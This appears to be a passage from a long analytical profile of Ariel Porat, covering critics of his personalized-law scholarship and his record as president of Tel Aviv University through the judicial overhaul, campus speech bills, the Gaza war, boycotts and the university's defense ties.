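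Porat's fullest public reply to critics came in 2020, when Tel Aviv University's law review published four responses to a Hebrew version of his article with Strahilevitz. Birnhack (2020), in *Personalized Privacy*, objected that the proposal rested on a "thin" idea of privacy. He defines privacy as a person's control over what happens to their data, including its collection and later use. But he saw promise in personalized defaults for the digital records people leave when they die.

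Porat replied that companies already collect the data for marketing, so the added intrusion would be small. A seller would see only the defaults that apply to a sale, not the profile behind them. He was willing to require people's consent before personalized defaults apply to them, but not before their data is used to design defaults for others, because he thought that requirement would defeat the scheme. He compared this use of data to counting cars at a junction to manage traffic, which hardly any driver would resist.

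The comparison understates the loss of privacy, because a traffic counter does not need to know who is in the car, whereas the guinea-pig method has to connect each person's choices with their personality and past behavior. A seller may also be able to guess part of a person's profile from the defaults it produces. Ben-Shahar defends the trade-off in UChicago News by arguing that data-driven rules would save 12,000 lives a year if they prevented 30 percent of some 40,000 annual traffic deaths. The 30 percent is an assumption, but the example shows what kind of evidence would justify the loss of privacy.

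Hila Shamir objected that personalized contracts could end the subsidy that makes many protective laws work, in which stronger consumers pay the same price for the same terms and so help pay for the protection of weaker ones. Porat answered that this applies mainly to mandatory protections, and that uniform rules can also make poorer consumers subsidize richer ones, as when careful buyers with little money pay for the returns of careless rich ones. If the law protects only those who need it and everyone still pays the same price, the subsidy to weaker consumers might even grow.

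This is a good answer if prices stay uniform. But the calculation about the careful and careless buyers works only when each pays for their own protection, and then the subsidy disappears. Porat doubted that such subsidies are justified where the law can protect people without them, so his disagreement with Shamir is partly about whether the subsidy is worth keeping at all. Shamir also feared that consumers with different contracts would be less likely to act together. Porat replied that people who wear different shoe sizes manage to feel solidarity. (Shoe sizes, admittedly, are seldom what consumers need to organize about.)

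Tal Zarsky warned about discrimination and stereotypes, and proposed a dedicated body to guard against them. Porat accepted the proposal and agreed that a default giving more of a mother's estate to her children could strengthen the belief that women care more about their children than men do. But he thought that using many variables would weaken such effects, and that a health warning aimed at an ethnic group with a high risk of disease could be worth the danger of stereotyping.

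### Equality, goals and political control

Ben-Shahar argues that different rules for different people need not violate equality before the law, because treating people alike when they differ in relevant ways is itself unequal, and an algorithm using many factors treats nobody simply as a member of a group. He accepts that personalized law suits constitutional rights poorly, and that it must not label people dangerous because of past discrimination against them. That condition is hard to meet, since past discrimination affects income, employment and arrest records. Sandra Mayson thinks that rules driven by big data are likely to have an unequal racial impact, and that people may lose the shared experience of obeying the same rules.

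Ben-Shahar and Porat present personalization as a tool that makes any law more precise, whatever its purpose. Eidenmueller (2022), in *Why Personalized Law?*, disputes that the tool is neutral. He argues that the program fits best with utilitarianism, which judges rules by total welfare and which he considers a highly problematic philosophy. In a shorter version, he calls the benefit of precision "a distraction" and warns that an uncompromising program would end in a "totalitarian dystopia".

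The charge is mostly fair as a description of Porat's own method, since the goal in the negligence example is to minimize total costs. But it does not apply to every use of personalization. Finland's fines are meant to make punishment hurt rich and poor offenders about equally, and people who are not utilitarians can support them.

Eidenmueller wants the state to concentrate on controlling personalization by powerful companies, whereas Verstein, writing for the Chicago symposium, thinks private lawmakers are often the best people to personalize rules. Porat wants the state to set personalized defaults, as it sets uniform ones now. That would keep sellers from writing the defaults in their own favor, but it would give the government a detailed profile of every consumer.

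Stremitzer (2024), in *The Political Economy of Personalized Law*, examines what happens when the government itself abuses this power. Uniform rules can protect minorities and make injustice easier to detect. If a bad rule binds everyone, powerful people have a reason to fight it, and its victims can see that they share a complaint. When each person has a separate rule, activists have less to organize around, and the system could degenerate into a social credit scheme that rewards and punishes citizens by score. Porat's advice to go "step by step", starting where the data are most reliable, guards against error more than against abuse. In the same journal issue, Ben-Shahar and Porat's *Personalized Law and the Problem of Misinformation* (2024) addresses another difficulty.

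Klass (2022), in *Tailoring ex Machina*, doubts that legislators could give an algorithm proper instructions. They would have to decide a law's goals and how much weight each gets before handing the work to data scientists. But people often discover what they want while comparing ways to get it, and drop or revise goals along the way. Klass also worries that individual commands without explanations threaten the rule of law. Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, likewise rejects the hope that AI could perfect legal rules to the point where each case has a single correct answer.

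Ben-Shahar (2026) has since taken up Klass's problem in *The Plausibility of Algorithmic Legal Commands*, which examines whether lawmakers can and should quantify a rule's objectives in advance. To set a speed limit this way, they would have to state how many hours of drivers' time are worth one life. Today, legislators can vote for 50 miles an hour without agreeing on that number.

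## Leading Tel Aviv University

As dean of the law faculty from 2002 to 2006, Porat founded an admissions program for students from Israel's geographic and social periphery, meaning regions far from the prosperous center and groups with less access to higher education. Like the personalized law he proposed much later, the program deliberately treated people differently. The rest of the university later adopted it. According to The Australian Jewish News' *At the heart of Israel's startup nation*, the program admits students to competitive departments with scores below the usual threshold if they excelled relative to their own class.

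The reasoning is presumably that a student who comes top in a weak school has more ability than a test score suggests. But places are limited, so a student admitted this way may displace one with a higher score. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the students do once they arrive. In a profile of its president-elect, Tel Aviv University called the program "pioneering" but gave no figures for admissions or graduation.

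According to Tel Aviv University (2019), Porat also set up joint master's programs in law with Berkeley and Northwestern, as well as student exchanges with foreign law schools. In 2013 and 2014 he chaired a steering committee on the entire university's academic structure. The university adopted the committee's recommendations before he became president.

### How the university chooses a president

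Israeli universities have two heads, a president and a rector. Broadly, the president runs the university, represents it in public and raises money, while the rector is responsible for teaching and research. The president has some influence over who becomes rector but does not make the appointment. In 2010, Hayadan reported, Tel Aviv University's president chaired the search committee for a new rector, and the senate, which represents the professors, elected the committee's candidate.

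In 2019 a search committee recommended Porat for president, the executive committee approved him unanimously, the senate voted for him by a large majority, and the Board of Governors confirmed him on May 19, according to Hayadan. He became the university's ninth president, succeeding Joseph Klafter. Klafter had won his own senate vote by 213 to 24, with 20 abstentions. Israel National News reported that Klafter's predecessor had been caught up in a power struggle between the faculty and university officials.

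Porat is now in his second five-year term. Accounts differ on whether he won it in February or May 2024. A news report from February 9 already described him as elected, so the Board of Governors may have given its approval in May, as it did in May 2019.

In his *Message from TAU President Prof. Ariel Porat Upon Taking Office in 2019*, Porat said that his years as dean had shown him the university beyond the law faculty. His aims included more interdisciplinary work, a more diverse faculty and student body, and a better standing for the humanities. The most specific was a mix of online and classroom teaching, which would reduce classroom hours and allow smaller groups. He later credited Mark Shtaif, rector until 2025, with a "dramatic transformation" in teaching.

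Porat told The Australian Jewish News that an 11-floor campus building will house startups and other companies. The university will choose companies that most interest its faculty over those that would pay the highest rent, because it wants professors and doctoral students to work with them.

Porat has said little about AI in his public statements as president, which is a little surprising given that he published a book on algorithmic law while in office. In the same interview, AI comes up as one of several possible areas of cooperation, including cybersecurity and entrepreneurship, that he discussed with officials at the University of Western Sydney.

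### The judicial overhaul of 2023

Porat had promised in 2019 to defend academic freedom, and from the end of 2022 he was often in open conflict with the government. Politicians had suggested repealing the criminal ban on racist speech and allowing discrimination in services, including medical care. In *An urgent message to the TAU community from President Porat*, he rejected the belief that majority support in the Knesset makes such ideas legitimate, and said that a democracy's most basic duty is to protect its minorities. He added that the university would not cooperate with any body that adopted a policy of wrongful discrimination.

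The government then set out to reduce the power of the courts. At first Porat acted with other university heads. In January, the heads of eight universities, including Tel Aviv, warned that the plan could drive researchers abroad and cut off international funds, according to Hebrew University's *Joint statement from the presidents and rectors of public universities* (2023). They asked for public debate and gradual change. On March 1, Tel Aviv's senate more bluntly called on the government to halt the legislation. In July, the presidents of the research universities announced a one-day personal strike without pay, according to Hebrew University's *The announcement of the President, the CEO and the Rector* (2023).

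The Knesset nevertheless voted on July 24 to stop the Supreme Court from overruling some government decisions as unreasonable. The court was due to hear challenges to the new law in September, and nobody knew whether the government would obey if it lost.

On August 8 Porat called on public and private organizations to shut down the economy if the government disobeyed the court, and to keep it shut until the government backed down. He saw "a very real threat of reaching a constitutional crisis", according to The Jerusalem Post's *TAU president, Israeli law firms call for a general strike against gov't*. Leading lawyers endorsed the call the same day, saying in AYR's *Large law firms* (2023) that it was not a political statement and did not depend on anyone's view of the reform, since a government must obey court rulings it dislikes. The Jerusalem Post reported that Tel Aviv University and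 four other institutions declared a labor dispute the next day, a step that prepares for a strike.

The plan resembles the liability rules in Porat's scholarship, in that it sets a penalty in advance to deter misconduct. The difficulty arises if the threat fails. Jaime Kardontchik, a physicist in Silicon Valley, complained in *Professor Ariel Porat's incendiary words* that a professor cannot turn an economy off and on again at will. A long strike would also have hurt many people who had no say in the government's actions.

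Some academics thought university presidents should not have taken sides. Times Higher Education's *Israeli leaders tread tightrope on way to constitutional showdown* (2023) described a petition to "keep academia out of the political game", which more than 300 people had signed, including some who opposed the law. Shtaif, Porat's rector, accused colleagues of silencing supporters of the reform, according to Israel National News. The complaint is serious because Porat had promised free expression at the university, though Shtaif did not name him. In October 2025 Porat wrote that the rift over the judicial overhaul threatened Israel no less than its external enemies did, and encouraged students to say what they thought about it. The Australian Jewish News reported a campus initiative in which left-leaning professors and activists from Likud, the main governing party, met to look for a compromise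 on the reform.

### Flags, dismissals and separate classes

Also in 2023, Limor Son Har-Melech of the far-right Otzma Yehudit party proposed punishing students who waved the Palestinian flag on campus. According to JNS's *Israel’s government delays debate on banning PLO flags on campus*, a first violation would bring a suspension of at least 30 days. A second would bring expulsion and a five-year ban on receiving an Israeli degree or having a foreign one recognized. Son Har-Melech argued that groups supporting terrorism were growing at universities under the guise of free expression, and that a democracy must be able to defend itself.

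Porat called the bill "fascist" and said the university would not enforce it, according to *University heads denounce coalition bill that would ban display of Palestinian flag* in The Times of Israel. He argued that the Palestinian Authority is neither an enemy state nor a terrorist organization, so flying its flag is protected speech. He expected that many students would rightly defy the ban and that he would have to expel them.

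His refusal is harder to reconcile with his call for a general strike, which rested on the duty to obey the Supreme Court. Porat answered that the flag law would be illegal and that the court would strike it down. This prediction was reasonable, since the attorney general also saw constitutional difficulties in the bill, but it leaves open what he would have done if the court had upheld the law.

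A 2024 bill would have let the Council for Higher Education order universities to dismiss academics for statements it considered incitement to terrorism or support for a terrorist organization, and cut the budgets of universities that refused. Porat objected to the bill in *The Eighth Front* (2024), an article for the newspaper Haaretz, though he granted that it looked reasonable at first, because incitement is already a crime and dismissal would only add a penalty. His main objections were that people could lose their livelihoods without a trial, and that the council's chair is the education minister, who might treat sympathy for the residents of Gaza as incitement. A university president would then have to dismiss a blameless professor or risk financial ruin while the courts spent years on the case.

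Porat also claimed that no professor in Israel had ever incited terrorism, using a narrow legal definition under which a statement must create a substantial risk of a terrorist act. People who wanted dismissals objected to a much wider range of statements. When Anat Matar, a lecturer at Tel Aviv, eulogized Walid Daka, a Palestinian militant who had died in Israeli custody, the right-wing movement Im Tirtzu demanded that the university dismiss her and criticized its president's silence. The university condemned her words but described them as a private statement, which it would examine under its policy on free expression, according to Ynet's *Tel Aviv University lecturer eulogizes terrorist Walid Daka*.

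In July 2026 the Knesset had before it a bill on separate classes for men and women in master's and doctoral programs. Supporters of separate classes argue that many ultra-Orthodox Jews will not study in mixed ones, so separation gives them a way into higher education and better jobs. Opponents answer that it makes discrimination against women part of academic life. Walla, an Israeli news site, reported on July 5 that Porat had ruled out gender segregation at Tel Aviv University and called the moves in the Knesset frightening. He could decline to offer separate classes if a law merely allowed them, but if it required them, he would face the same choice as with the flag bill.

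### Gaza and academic boycotts

Palestinian colleagues criticized Porat's statements about the war in Gaza. In a speech on November 7, 2023, a month after the Hamas attack on Israel, he referred to Amalek, a people the Israelites are commanded to destroy in the Bible. In April 2024, 73 current and former Palestinian academics at Israeli institutions cited such language when they wrote to the association of university heads about their own lack of safety. The association did not reply publicly. Porat wrote to the seven signatories from his own university, defending the reference and his record on academic freedom and inviting them to contact him if they ever felt unsafe.

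Khaled Furani, a Palestinian professor of anthropology at the university, took up that invitation in August 2024 with *A Letter to the President of Tel Aviv University*. He accepted that Porat might have meant Amalek as an analogy but still thought the word was dangerous. He also objected that Porat had raised money for students serving in the army reserves and had said nothing about the destruction of Gaza's universities. Above all, he thought Porat blamed the current government for faults that belonged to the state. But Furani wrote that Porat stood out among university presidents for protecting his staff and being willing to listen. During the violence of May 2021, Porat had phoned him on a Saturday morning to check that his family was safe.

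In July 2025 Porat and four other university presidents wrote to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu about hunger in Gaza. PNN's *Heads of Five Israeli Universities Urge Netanyahu to End Starvation in Gaza* (2025) dates the letter to July 28. In the *Open Letter from University Presidents* by Chen, Cohen and colleagues, the five asked Netanyahu to have the army do more to relieve the crisis, whatever Hamas's responsibility for it, and to condemn calls by ministers and Knesset members to destroy Gaza and displace its people. Such acts, according to prominent legal experts, would be war crimes and crimes against humanity. This was strong language for heads of public institutions in wartime, but it probably would not have satisfied Furani, because the presidents addressed the conduct of the war and not the nature of the state.

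Foreign critics have called for boycotts of Israeli universities. Porat told The Australian Jewish News that much of the damage comes from what he calls "soft BDS", after the movement for boycott, divestment and sanctions. He said that conference organizers stop inviting Israelis and research groups leave them out of European Union grant applications, without announcing a boycott. He suspected that some journals had also become less willing to publish Israelis. He admitted that any one rejected paper might be weaker, and he gave no figures for the overall trend.

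Porat's main argument against boycotts is that the Israeli government does not care about pressure on academia, so a boycott harms research in Israel and abroad without changing policy. His own record supports this somewhat, since he had opposed the government for years and it had tried to tighten its control over universities. But the argument applies only to boycotts meant to influence the government. Other supporters of a boycott want universities to change their own conduct, particularly their work with the military.

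The war and the boycotts also make recruiting harder. In Tel Aviv University's *Update from the President* (2026), a March letter to governors and donors, Porat wrote that persuading Israeli researchers to return after training abroad would be the "central imperative" of Israeli academia in the coming months and years. He said the university was managing to do this for now, but not easily.

### Ties to the defense establishment

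In *Operation “Roaring Lion”* (2026), written during the war with Iran, Porat credited academia with strengthening Israel's economy, social cohesion and security. He recalled with pride that some alumni had developed missile defense systems.

That view caused conflict on July 16, 2026, when Danny Gold, the head of military research at the Defense Ministry, spoke at the university's doctoral graduation. Rapoport and Porath (2026) described the speech in *How Tel Aviv University serves Israel's security state*, an article for +972 Magazine, an online publication critical of Israeli policy toward the Palestinians. Gold showed footage of airstrikes in Tehran and slides promoting arms companies. Some graduates and relatives walked out. Faculty members affiliated with the group Academia for Equality then wrote that the speech was another step in the university's "growing militarization".

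The administration told senior faculty that inviting Gold had been "a mistake" because his presentation had distressed children, bereaved families and traumatized soldiers. But Porat and the new rector, Noga Kronfeld-Schor, called the charge of militarization "a lie and a fabrication" and said it helped people who wanted to boycott Israeli academia. Rapoport and Porath disagreed, pointing to partnerships with the army and efforts to recruit students into the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service.

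The university had already answered similar charges in *A Direct Response to Boycott Criticisms*, which was circulating by October 2025. It said it was fully independent of the government and the military. It described the Institute for National Security Studies, which critics associate with a doctrine of disproportionate force, as an affiliated but independent think tank whose researchers were not on the faculty. It said the Erez Program for soldiers was largely a humanities education meant to encourage critical and ethical thinking. It acknowledged that its engineers worked with the defense industry, but said that Stanford and MIT did comparable work and that most of its engineering research had civilian aims, such as clean water and medical diagnosis.

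These are fair answers to the claim that the university is an arm of the military, but the comparison with American universities is a weaker answer to the faculty members' complaint that the ties were growing. In *Tel Aviv University bemoans boycotts* (2026), also for +972, Nissi Peli gave two recent examples. In December, the university and the Defense Ministry held DefenseTech Week, a conference on subjects such as drones and AI-driven warfare, on campus for the second year running. In late October, Porat announced a new post, vice president for industry relations and entrepreneurship, for Hagai Itkin, who had spent 20 years in the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency.

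Peli interprets the appointment as a decision to deepen ties with the arms industry. The job covers industry in general, and Itkin already chaired the company that commercializes the university's inventions, so there were ordinary business reasons to choose him. But in his letter to the faculty, Porat also cited Itkin's "senior positions in the defense establishment" as a qualification.
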